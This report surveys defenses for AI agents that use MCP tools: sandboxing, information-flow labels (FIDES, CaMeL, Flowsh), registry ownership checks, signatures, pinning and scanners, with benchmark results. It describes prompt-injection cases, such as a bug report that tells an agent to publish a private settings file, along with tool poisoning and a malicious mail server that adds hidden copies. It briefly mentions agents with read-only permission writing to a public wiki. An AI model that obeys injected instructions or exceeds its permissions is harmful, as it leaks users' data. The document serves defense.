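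Blocking uploads but allowing the agent to read pages doesn't fully prevent leaks, because a web address can itself carry data. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, mention OpenAI agents that had permission only to read the web but still wrote to a public wiki. They argue that a fixed list of sites will be either unsafe or too strict, since fetching a page is usually harmless and leaks data only when the address contains something confidential. A filter could instead list complete addresses, so that the model couldn't add data to them, but then the agent couldn't search the open web.

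### Separate agents for separate data

An agent can't leak data it never receives. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes two designs based on this idea. AirGapAgent limits the private data supplied to a conversation, while IsolateGPT gives each application its own context and controls communication between applications. If a malicious web page misleads one agent, that agent still can't read a payroll file in another agent's context.

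This protection weakens when the agents exchange ordinary text, because one agent can pass an attacker's instructions to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) proposes multi-CaMeL, a system that sends trusted instructions through one channel and data from tools through another. The model that plans the receiving agent's work gets the instructions but doesn't read the data alongside them.

### The NSA's advice

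The NSA's May 2026 guidance recommends all of these measures. It advises organizations to put agents, tools, models and users in separate trust zones, each with its own controls, and to match tools to the sensitivity of the data they handle. Tools for public data, such as weather reports, can be grouped together, while tools for health or financial records need separate, explicit access controls. For private data, the agency prefers a server that runs locally.

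It also recommends isolating each tool with the operating system's security features and denying servers any files or internal networks they don't need. Outgoing connections should go through a filtering proxy or a product that looks for sensitive data, with rules for specific addresses and access methods. Such rules are more precise than allowing a whole site, because they can permit a download from one address without permitting an upload to another.

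The NSA advises treating every tool's output as untrusted input to the next tool, even if the organization has vetted both. This directly addresses the danger of combining tools. But one filter it suggests, a search for forbidden keywords, would miss malicious instructions written in ordinary language.

The NSA also warns that some systems automatically look up tool names in public registries or among local modules, and that attackers have used naming collisions to make these systems load malicious code. Many MCP clients cannot require a unique identifier or a strict rule for choosing between tools. This can undermine the other measures, since a trust zone for financial tools does little good if the host loads an attacker's tool into it. The NSA gives no test results for its recommendations and cautions that security proxies built for MCP are still immature.

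### How a data-flow rule works

Isolation sets limits before the agent starts work. A data-flow rule can let the agent read more, because it takes account of what the agent has already read before allowing an outgoing call. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, adapt the method from older work on computer security. It has three steps:

1. Software outside the model gives each value one label for secrecy and one for trustworthiness.
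2. When the agent combines values, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. Private is stricter than public, and untrusted is stricter than trusted.
3. Before an outgoing call, the software compares the labels with the destination. It can allow the call, block it or ask a person.

When a model combines a trusted private file with an untrusted public web page, the result is treated as both untrusted and private. The model may have used only one of them, but the software can't reliably tell which parts of the input influenced the output, so it assumes all of them did.

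A secrecy label can also list the people allowed to read something. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both:

{Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ben, Chloe, Dev} = {Ben, Chloe}

These labels can prevent accidental leaks as well as attacks. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to answer some emails. One is from Priya and includes unpublished sales figures, and another is from Marco, who isn't authorized to see them. After the agent has read both emails, only Alex is allowed to read its output, so it can't reply to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on the original email, the reply could go out automatically.

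### Tracing a private file and an untrusted document

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an attack on an agent that handles bug reports in a public GitHub repository. The agent can read files and post public comments. A stranger's bug report contains hidden instructions for the agent to publish a private settings file.

| Step | Label on the new material | Label on everything read so far | Decision |
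|---|---|---|---|
| User makes a request | Trusted, public | Trusted, public | No check needed |
| Agent reads the bug report | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Allowed |
| Agent reads the settings file | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private | Allowed |
| Agent tries to post the file's contents | None | Untrusted, private | Refused, because comments may contain only public data |

The malicious instructions can make the model read the private file and write the comment. Depending on its settings, the software then either blocks the call that would post the comment to GitHub or asks the user to approve it. The result would be the same if the agent read the file before the bug report. If the agent had never opened the private file, it could have posted its comment normally.

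The agent also has a tool for changing files, which rejects calls made after the agent has read untrusted text. The bug report therefore can't make the agent alter the repository either.

Costa and colleagues distinguish two rules that an organization can use separately or together. The trust rule forbids untrusted data from influencing an important action, and the secrecy rule requires that everyone who receives the data be allowed to read it. If a call has to satisfy only the trust rule, a user could send a private file to a new client on purpose, but a stranger's document couldn't cause the agent to send it. However, the model could still send the wrong file by mistake.

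*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares such rules with a written warning to the model. One rule let the agent read any file but blocked an email if both untrusted and sensitive data had reached the agent's context. This rule stopped all five attempts to steal data, as did a stricter rule that also limited reading. The warning alone stopped none of five. The test was small, but it illustrates the difference between asking the model to behave safely and checking its calls.

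### Using text without letting it control the agent

A simple data-flow rule soon makes an agent much less useful. Once the agent has read one untrusted page, its whole context becomes untrusted, and it may be unable to send a message or update a calendar. CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, avoids this by dividing the work. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its three parts:

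- A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out.
- A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts information from it.
- An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools, and records where each value came from and who may read it. It checks the organization's rules before each call.

A prompt injection in a document may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can't call a tool or instruct the planning model. It can only supply a wrong value, such as an incorrect email address, which the interpreter still treats as untrusted. Willison (2025) welcomed the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after more than two years of "alarmingly little progress".

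Microsoft's FIDES (Costa and colleagues) uses a similar division but lets the planning model work one step at a time. FIDES hides a tool's result only when reading it would make the context's labels stricter. The model then gets a reference to the hidden text, which it can pass to another tool without reading the text.

If the user wants an agent to send three recent emails to a colleague, the planner can pass on a reference to the emails without reading them. If the user wants a summary, the quarantined model can write it, and the planner can pass that on unread too.

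Requests that depend on an email's contents are harder. If the user asks the agent to create a calendar event whenever an email requests a meeting, the planner has to know whether an email contains such a request. FIDES's design lets the quarantined model answer that question only with yes or no, which leaves almost no room for an attacker's instructions. The quarantined model can then extract the meeting details for the calendar tool. An attacker could still cause a false answer or a wrong time, so the rule has to permit that limited influence.

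### What the tests of CaMeL and FIDES found

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With FIDES's rules turned off, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, both using GPT-4o. With the rules on, no attacks succeeded against either agent, so FIDES's hidden values mainly help the agent complete more tasks under those rules.

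AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers excluded all three after checking by hand to reach zero. They didn't count calls that the rules blocked, messages that the rules allowed, or attacks that only changed the text of an answer. So the zero means that no attack broke the rules, but an attacker might still have affected the result. The researchers also marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, whereas real users don't have a list of every place where an attacker might write.

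The rules had a large effect on ordinary tasks:

| Environment | Ordinary agent without rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of these failures were intended. Several banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid when the file is untrusted. In other cases, GPT-4o handled the references badly or read something it didn't need. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, the completion rate for travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that calls to the quarantined model add time and tokens, but they don't give the total overhead.

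CaMeL also stopped all 629 attacks in a later AgentDojo test reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), but with a greater loss of usefulness. It completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the SecureClaw system completed 59. *AgentSys* (2026) found that CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens with GPT-4o-mini, more than seven times the 0.82 million used without a defense. Developers of competing systems ran both tests. SecureClaw's developers also had to adapt CaMeL to their test setup, so it may be able to complete more tasks than they measured.

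CaMeL's planner has to write the program before it sees what the tools return. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* found that the planner needed complete descriptions of the tools' output formats to perform reasonably well. Developers can write these once for each set of tools, but many existing tools don't have them.

The overhead can be even larger when an agent controls a computer screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that on 17 tasks, CaMeL increased the model's output from about 13,000 to 456,000 tokens and its input from 1.8 million to 2.95 million. The evaluation allowed several attempts at each task with defenses on, which may explain part of the increase. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) also describes the delay from data-flow methods as a practical problem for agents that have to respond quickly.

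### Bringing data-flow rules to the command line

Flowsh, which Kim and colleagues introduced in November 2026, is a strong newer system because it works with ordinary shell commands. These are harder to control than an email tool, since one command can start other programs and open files that aren't named in the command. Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox and observes which files it opens and which network addresses it contacts. It blocks a forbidden request before any data leaves, and keeps file changes separate until its rules or a person allow them. It also stores labels with the files, so a secret saved in one session is still treated as secret in the next.

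The researchers used 17 office and research tasks, 19 attacks based on them, and 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for command-line work. They ran each test three times with GPT-6.2 Sol. To measure the defense without help from the model, they assumed an attacker fully controlled the model's output once the model had read the malicious text.

The table shows the results when nobody could approve a blocked action. The attack totals differ because they exclude runs in which the malicious text never reached the model.

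| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Office and research tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that allows everything | 51 of 51 | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| Standard sandbox | 3 of 39 | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox | 0 of 39 | 47.1% | 2.2% |
| Data-flow rules without shell monitoring | 0 of 32 | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| Flowsh | 0 of 40 | 58.8% | 61.8% |

The standard sandbox, based on Claude Code's settings, completed more tasks than Flowsh, and all three successful attacks altered a project file without leaking data. But the attempted leaks went to the attacker's own server, so they didn't test whether the sandbox would stop an upload to an allowed site. Such uploads are the main weakness of a fixed list of allowed sites.

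Flowsh completed all 18 runs that needed only trusted data and all six that combined untrusted text with public data. It completed only six of the 27 runs that needed both untrusted text and private data. People most need protection on these tasks, because adding a tool that can send data out completes the lethal trifecta.

Allowing approvals raised Flowsh's overall completion rate on the office and research tasks to 88.2%. Flowsh needed about 1.2 approvals per completed task, compared with 6.7 for the allow-everything sandbox when every action it couldn't guarantee was safe required approval. But Kim and colleagues used an ideal approver that rejected every attack and accepted everything else. Real people do much worse, as Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands showed. Flowsh's prompts give more information about where data would go, but the researchers haven't tested whether that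 improves people's decisions.

Completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer and used 17% to 55% more tokens with Flowsh than with the sandbox that allows everything. These increases are far smaller than CaMeL's sevenfold increase in AgentSys's test, although the models and tasks were different. Four of Flowsh's developers also worked on FIDES, so an independent test would be useful.

CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks CaMeL's plan before running any tools. Suppose a plan reads a chat channel, asks the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in the messages, and sends a message there. If a rule requires a trusted recipient, CaMeLoT can reject the plan immediately because anyone in the channel could have supplied the address. It can also return the reason to the planning model, which can try another approach. CaMeL alone would detect the problem only when it tried to send the message.

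This can save the work of starting a plan that is bound to fail. CaMeL still has to check facts that become known only while the plan runs, such as who may read a particular document. CaMeLoT may also reject safe plans, because it simplifies loops to keep the number of possible paths manageable.

### Which products use these defenses?

Sandboxes are already part of products such as Claude Code and Codex, while data-flow rules are mostly experimental. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework in May 2026, but developers have to turn it on. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, also has experimental support. Microsoft says this support covers some tools from GitHub's MCP server but none from other servers.

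GitHub's server can label material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. A host that enforces rules on these labels should stop the Pac-Man attack when the agent tries to publish private data. Microsoft has released a gateway that can add labels for servers that lack them, and the company suggests using MCP's tool annotations as a partial source for those labels. Someone still has to write and maintain rules for each server. CaMeL is available as research software, and Flowsh is a prototype.

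### Wrong labels and false destinations

A missing label can undo the protection. Microsoft's Agent Framework treats an unlabeled tool as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets to label a payroll tool may let its data go anywhere. Microsoft is considering a stricter default. Flowsh's example settings treat an unlabeled file as untrusted and readable only by the user, which is safer but causes more interruptions.

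Labels can also be too simple. GitHub labels everything in a private repository as trusted, even though an employee may have pasted in a stranger's bug report. Flowsh gives all material from one website the same label, so it can't distinguish a company's own GitHub page from an attacker's.

Even correct labels don't guarantee a correct answer. A malicious email could make FIDES's quarantined model write an empty summary, which the agent could then send without breaking a rule. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), attacks that corrupt an agent's data without changing its plan succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL. A stricter rule could require every input to be trusted, but then an agent couldn't pay the amount on an invoice from outside the company.

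An agent can leak information without copying any private text. If an agent visits a public website only when a confidential email confirms a merger, someone who can see the visit learns about the merger, even if the request contains nothing private. Costa and colleagues accept this limitation because preventing such leaks completely would stop agents from making most outside calls after reading a secret.

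A tool that gives a false destination defeats the check more directly. The postmark-mcp server added a hidden copy to messages after agents had passed them to it, so a data-flow rule would have approved any message that its intended recipients were allowed to read. An outgoing filter might also have missed the copy, because the server needed permission to contact the mail service anyway.

Costa et al. and Kim et al. both assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so their zero attack rates don't cover tool poisoning. A host can reduce the danger by treating each outside server as a separate destination for data. Croce and South's weather server could then receive a city name but not a bank balance, regardless of the stated use. This works for servers that don't need private data. But an email server has to receive the user's mail, so the host first needs to know who runs it.

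## How can a host check that a tool is the one it claims to be?

A host can check who published a tool, whether it has changed and where a call will go, but none of these checks shows that the tool is safe. The word "verified" can refer to any of them, so a user who sees it beside a tool may assume more than anyone has checked. There are really four separate questions:

| Question | Main defense | What the defense can miss |
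|---|---|---|
| Who published the tool? | Ownership checks and signatures | A dishonest publisher, or an attacker using an honest publisher's account |
| Has the tool changed since the user approved it? | Pinning | A tool that was malicious from the start |
| Will this call reach the approved tool? | Names that include the server, or refusal of duplicates | A model that selects the wrong tool |
| Does the tool behave well? | Scanning and testing | Harmful code or text that looks ordinary |

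A tool can pass one check and fail another. Postmark did not publish the fake postmark-mcp server, and the server's code became malicious in version 1.0.16. But calls always reached the server the user had installed, so a routing check would have found nothing wrong.

### What the standard requires

The MCP specification marks its requirements with "MUST" and its advice with "SHOULD". A host that has a reason to depart from the advice can still comply with the standard. On tool names and server identity, the specification mostly gives advice:

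| Subject | November 2025 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Two tools on one server with the same name | Advises against it | Advises against it |
| Tools on different servers with the same name | Not covered in the rules on tools | Advises hosts to tell them apart |
| The name a server gives itself | Not covered in the rules on tools | Advises hosts not to rely on it for security decisions |
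| Stored tool lists | No hint about how long a list stays fresh | Requires servers to give a hint, which hosts may use |

The Model Context Protocol's November 2025 rules left hosts to resolve name collisions between tools from different servers. The July 2026 rules suggest putting a server identifier in front of each tool's name.

The host shouldn't use the name the server reports as that identifier. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), servers supply their own names and version numbers, and the protocol doesn't verify them, so a fake server can call itself "Postmark". It can also supply an icon, which hosts must treat as untrusted.

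Storing a tool list doesn't stop the server from changing its tools either. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* describes a value that a server sends with its list to indicate how long the host may treat the list as fresh. If the value is five minutes, the server can still change its tools after one minute. After five minutes, the host should fetch a new list the next time it needs one, but the caching rules don't require it to compare that list with the one the user approved. The official Python toolkit sets the value to zero by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*.

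One July 2026 requirement is more useful for spotting changes. A server's tool list may depend on the user's permissions but must not vary between connections, so a security reviewer and an employee with the same permissions should see the same tools. A malicious server can break this rule and show the reviewer a harmless list, so the host has to check the list it receives.

### Ownership checks in the MCP Registry

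The official MCP Registry is a public catalog that checks who controls each server's name. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that each name begins with a GitHub account or web domain, and that only someone who controls that account or domain can publish under it. The registry doesn't store the servers' programs, which stay on services such as npm and PyPI.

Suppose a developer with the GitHub account "ana" wants to list an email server that she has published on npm:

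1. Ana logs in through GitHub, which allows her to use registry names that begin with io.github.ana. To use a name based on her company's web domain, she would have to prove that she controls the domain.
2. She adds the server's full registry name to a settings file inside the npm package.
3. She submits the entry. The registry looks up the package and accepts the entry only if the name inside the package matches.

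The login stops a stranger from publishing under Ana's name. They also can't list her package in their own entry, because they can't edit it to add the matching name. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* describes similar checks for other package types. For example, PyPI packages need the name in their public description, and container images need it in a label. A remote server has no package to inspect, so its address has to be on the publisher's verified domain, according to StackOne.

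For one kind of downloadable bundle, the entry must instead include a fingerprint of the file. Hosts check this fingerprint before installation, but the registry doesn't. If someone swaps the file at the download address, the fingerprint no longer matches and the host can reject the file.

These checks can fail if the software that runs them has a flaw. Fluid Attacks' *Insecure functionality In github.com/modelcontextprotocol/registry* lists a flaw that let someone with a new GitHub account claim a public container image without the required label. The person still couldn't publish under anyone else's name, but the registry's link between the server's name and the image no longer proved that the same person controlled both.

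### What a proven publisher does not prove

The publisher of the fake postmark-mcp server could have passed an ownership check with their own GitHub account, because they controlled the npm package and could have added the matching name. They could not have published under Postmark's web domain. The check would therefore have helped only users who looked at the first part of the name and knew which account or domain Postmark used.

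A proven name can also mislead a user who checks it, because an attacker can register a web domain that resembles a trusted one and then prove control of it. SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries* (Singh) concludes that the official registry has solved the problem of finding servers, but that typosquatting persists and the problem of trust remains unsolved. SafeDep sells software security, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the registry's own rules support it.

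Control of a name can also change hands. If a developer's domain expires, a stranger who buys it may be able to prove ownership. An attacker with stolen publishing credentials can publish under the name without waiting for a domain to expire. In Cline's case, someone used the company's access token to release the altered version, so a check on the publisher's account would have shown the correct account.

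Ownership also doesn't show that the code is harmless. The registry leaves code scanning to package services and to the marketplaces that reuse its data. People can report malicious servers and impersonators, which the maintainers can then remove (Model Context Protocol, 2025). But Model Context Protocol's moderation policy allows servers to stay in the registry even if they have security flaws or do the same thing as other servers. Some of those duplicates will be legitimate alternatives, and if the maintainers banned duplicates, they would have to judge many close cases.

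Removal may also take time to reach users. The registry marks an entry as deleted but normally keeps its data available, and each marketplace decides whether to stop listing it. Removing the entry doesn't uninstall the server from computers that already have it.

### Signed definitions

A signature can link a tool's definition to its publisher even if the host gets the definition from someone else's marketplace. *ETDI* (2025) proposes adding signatures to MCP to counter lookalike tools and changes to a tool after approval. The publisher signs the definition with a private key, which it keeps secret, and gives hosts the matching public key. A host can then use the public key to check that the holder of the private key signed this exact text.

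If an attacker changes one word of the description in a signed tool definition, the signature no longer matches, and the attacker can't forge the publisher's signature without the publisher's private key. The attacker could still sign the altered definition with a different key, and that signature would also be valid, so the host needs a reliable way to learn which key belongs to which publisher.

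The proposal also has a version that uses OAuth, a common system for granting one application access to another. This version adds an identity provider, a service that verifies the identity of each party, so a company can manage trust centrally instead of distributing keys for each tool. The company then depends on that provider to identify publishers correctly.

*ETDI* distinguishes checking the tool from checking the user. A paid tool may ask for a token that proves the user has a subscription. This protects the tool's owner from people who haven't paid, but it gives the user no evidence about the tool. Someone who logs in to a server through a familiar sign-in page may easily assume that the login also verifies the tool.

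A signature covers only the data that the publisher signed. If the publisher signed only the tool's definition, they can change the code behind it without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole program would let a host detect changes by outsiders, but a dishonest publisher could still sign a malicious version. So could an attacker who has taken over the publisher's release system, as happened to the elementary-data project.

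### Pinning, with an example

Pinning means recording a tool's exact version or fingerprint and refusing changes until someone reviews them. It can protect a user even if the publisher turns malicious, because it compares the tool with its earlier state.

Suppose a user approves a tool called send_email. Its description is "Sends an email from the user's account", and its inputs are a recipient, a subject and a message. A host could pin the tool as follows:

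1. It puts the name, description and input list into one piece of text, always in the same order.
2. It runs the text through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a standard choice, produces 64 letters and digits. This code is the fingerprint.
3. It stores the fingerprint with the server's approved address or package.
4. Whenever it receives the tool's definition again, it calculates a new fingerprint and compares the two.
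5. If they differ, it withholds the tool from the model and shows the user the old and new definitions.

SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, so a rewritten description has practically no chance of having the same fingerprint by accident. The fixed order in the first step prevents false alarms when a server sends the same information in a different order. The host also has to withhold the new definition from the model, because a poisoned description can affect the model even if it never calls that tool.

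In Microsoft's invoice example, the fingerprint would have changed when the attacker rewrote the approved service's description, and the host could have stopped the new text from reaching the model.

The same fingerprint would have missed the change to postmark-mcp, because it covers only the tool's name, description and inputs, and the attacker added the hidden copy in the server's code. Pinning the package to version 1.0.15 would have worked, because the computer would have kept running that version until the user accepted 1.0.16.

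| Change | Fingerprint of the definition | Pinned package version |
|---|---|---|
| A remote server rewrites a description | Detects it | Doesn't apply, because the user has no package |
| A new package release rewrites a description | Detects it | Holds it back |
| A new package release changes only the code | Misses it | Holds it back |
| A remote server changes only its code | Misses it | Doesn't apply |
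| The tool was malicious when the user approved it | Misses it | Keeps the malicious version |

Remote servers are the hardest to check because the program runs on the owner's machine, and the user sees only its definition and its replies. The protocol's July 2026 revision lets each request go to any of several machines behind one address (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so two calls a second apart could reach different copies of the program. The user has to trust the owner to make sure each copy does what its definition says.

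The fingerprint should include a tool's annotations if the host uses them to decide when to ask for approval. Otherwise, a server could relabel a destructive tool as read-only without changing the fingerprint. Tool results can't be included because they are supposed to change with each call, so pinning doesn't protect against malicious instructions in a result.

Version numbers are less reliable for container images, because a version tag can later point to a different image. Pinning the digest, a fingerprint of the image itself, is safer. A pinned program may still download other files when it starts, and the pin doesn't cover those. The fake crypto-exchange servers fetched much of their malware this way.

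Pinning also requires users to review updates from honest developers. A user with ten servers that each change once a month would face 120 reviews a year. Many people will accept those changes as readily as they accept other prompts, and few could find one malicious line in a new release. A pin that users can override with one click would have delayed the postmark-mcp theft but might not have prevented it.

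Delaying updates can still help when other people are looking for malicious releases. Cline's altered version and the tampered Claude Code extension were each available for less than half a day. Users who already had clean versions and waited a full day before accepting new ones would have avoided both. They would also have waited a day for urgent security fixes, so a company using this rule needs a way to make exceptions.

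### Making sure the call reaches the approved tool

A host can distinguish tools that share a name by adding a server label to each tool's name. Claude Code builds such names from "mcp", the server's name and the tool's name, according to ToolUniverse's *MCP Tool Name Shortening*.

These longer names can exceed length limits. ToolUniverse describes calls that failed because a name was over 64 characters, although the MCP specification suggests a maximum of 128. Under the 64-character limit, Claude Code's pattern leaves 37 characters for the tool name if the server name has 20. ToolUniverse shortens its names automatically. A host that just cuts off the ends could make two names identical, so it should check for duplicates afterward.

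Other products handle duplicates in different ways:

| Product | What happens to duplicate names | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Spring AI, by default | Adds a counter to later duplicates | The number doesn't identify the server |
| Stacklok's gateway, with a priority list | Keeps the tool from the preferred server | The other tool disappears |
| Stacklok's gateway, with manual names | Won't start until someone renames the duplicates | Someone has to do the work |

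With Spring's counter, a name such as "alt_1_search" tells the user and the model nothing about who runs the tool.

Stacklok's gateway combines several servers and presents them to the host as one. With the manual setting, an administrator who connects GitHub and Jira could rename their two "create_issue" tools so that each name shows where the issue will go. For the priority setting, Stacklok advises administrators to put every server on the priority list if they want the gateway to keep the preferred tool when an unlisted server has a tool with the same name.

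Names still don't prove identity. If a user installs a fake server and labels it "postmark", the host will add that label to the fake server's tools and correctly route calls for those tools to the fake server. A host can also ignore the label when routing calls, as Li and Gao found with Cursor, which showed the model a server prefix but didn't use it.

### How well do scanners judge behavior?

Scanners try to determine whether a tool will do harm, which the other checks do not cover. Their results depend heavily on whether they analyze the tool's description, its code or its behavior when it runs.

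In *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks*, Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues (2026) tested the text-matching rules from Cisco's scanner on 142 tool descriptions, 48 of them poisoned. They also trained three kinds of classifier to tell poisoned descriptions from harmless ones. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) ran Cisco's rules on tool lists from 1,871 agent sessions, 731 of them malicious.

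| Test | Malicious cases caught | Other cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mattsson and colleagues: Cisco's rules | 10 of 48 (20.8%) | 6 of 94 (6.4%) |
| Mattsson and colleagues: trained classifiers | 48 of 48 (100%) | 0 of 94 (0%) |
| *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*: Cisco's rules | 15.9% | 16.3% |

In the session test, the rules flagged malicious sessions at almost the same rate as other sessions, so a flag did not help identify malicious sessions. Malicious sessions made up 39% of all sessions and about 38% of flagged ones. The rules missed reworded instructions and attacks that changed only the code.

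That test may be somewhat unfair to the scanner. A session counted as malicious only if the attack took effect, so some "false" alarms could have been correct warnings about tampered servers whose attacks failed. The test also comes from a paper promoting its own detector, which uses operating system records. But Mattsson and colleagues independently found that the rules missed about four fifths of poisoned descriptions.

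Their classifiers' perfect score may also overstate how well they detect poisoned descriptions. All the poisoned descriptions came from the MCPTox benchmark, while the harmless ones came from trusted publishers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Atlassian, and other prominent projects. The classifiers may partly have learned to distinguish the two sources. They also associated words like "must" and "should" with attacks, which would not help them detect the persuasive descriptions that Jia and colleagues produced without obvious commands.

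The test was also too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of around 3%, which would mean about 300 false alarms in 10,000 harmless descriptions. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.1% of harmless descriptions still has about a 5% chance of getting 94 in a row right, since 0.969⁹⁴ ≈ 0.05.

Mattsson and colleagues built their classifier into a program that checks a tool after the model selects it and before the host runs it. This check could block a direct call to a malicious tool, but it might miss tool shadowing, because the model never has to select the malicious tool in that attack. Checking every tool's description before the model reads any of them would be safer.

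Cisco's scanner did much better in Hu and colleagues' tests on code that steals files. The scanner has more than one mode, including one described by Zha and colleagues that follows data through the source code and uses a language model to compare the code with the tool's stated purpose. Knowing that a tool was scanned with Cisco's product therefore means little without knowing which mode was used.

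*When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested MCP-scan on 120 generated malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. The scanner detected only four, all of which had poisoned descriptions. It also had to start each server to scan it, so any malicious startup code would run before the scan finished. Anyone scanning an unfamiliar server this way should use an isolated machine. The test doesn't show how well later versions of MCP-scan perform.

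False alarms can also outnumber real problems. In a 2026 audit of 33 servers with 433 tools, AppSec Santa found that six of a pattern scanner's 27 alarms were genuine concerns. The other 21 were wrong, which the site calls a false-positive rate of about 78%. That figure is the share of alarms that were wrong, not the share of harmless tools that were flagged. The wrong alarms involved at most 21 of the 433 tools, or about 5%.

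Better figures exist for finding programming mistakes. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) analyzes a server's code and then runs the server to confirm suspected flaws. In a test on 260 servers, it raised no false alarms and missed 7.7% of the vulnerable ones. But it looks for flaws that an attacker could exploit in an honest server, so it could miss a malicious server that has no such flaw, such as one that deliberately copies its users' email.

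Scanning each tool description separately can also miss malicious instructions spread across several tools, as Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *ShareLock*.

### What hosts and registries had adopted by late 2026

Hosts had made more visible progress on checking names than on the other checks. *MCP Tool Namespacing and Wall Time Tracking in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, April 2026) reported that some products added server prefixes or rejected duplicate names, while others still used whichever server connected first. MCP issued its advice on name collisions three months later, but Kumar's tests in September showed that some hosts still had not adopted the better practice.

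MCP-scan can pin trusted tools and check for later changes, according to *MCP-DPT* (2026), but a user has to choose to run it. The July 2026 specification defines no signature field for a tool's definition, so hosts can't expect servers to provide the signatures that ETDI proposes.

The official registry checked ownership, but it was still in preview, according to its documentation. Hosts are meant to get registry data through other marketplaces instead of connecting directly. A marketplace can add code reviews and ratings, or it can list servers without vetting them, as OX found registries doing in 2026. Users who copy a server straight from GitHub, as victims of the fake crypto-exchange servers did, bypass the registry's check.
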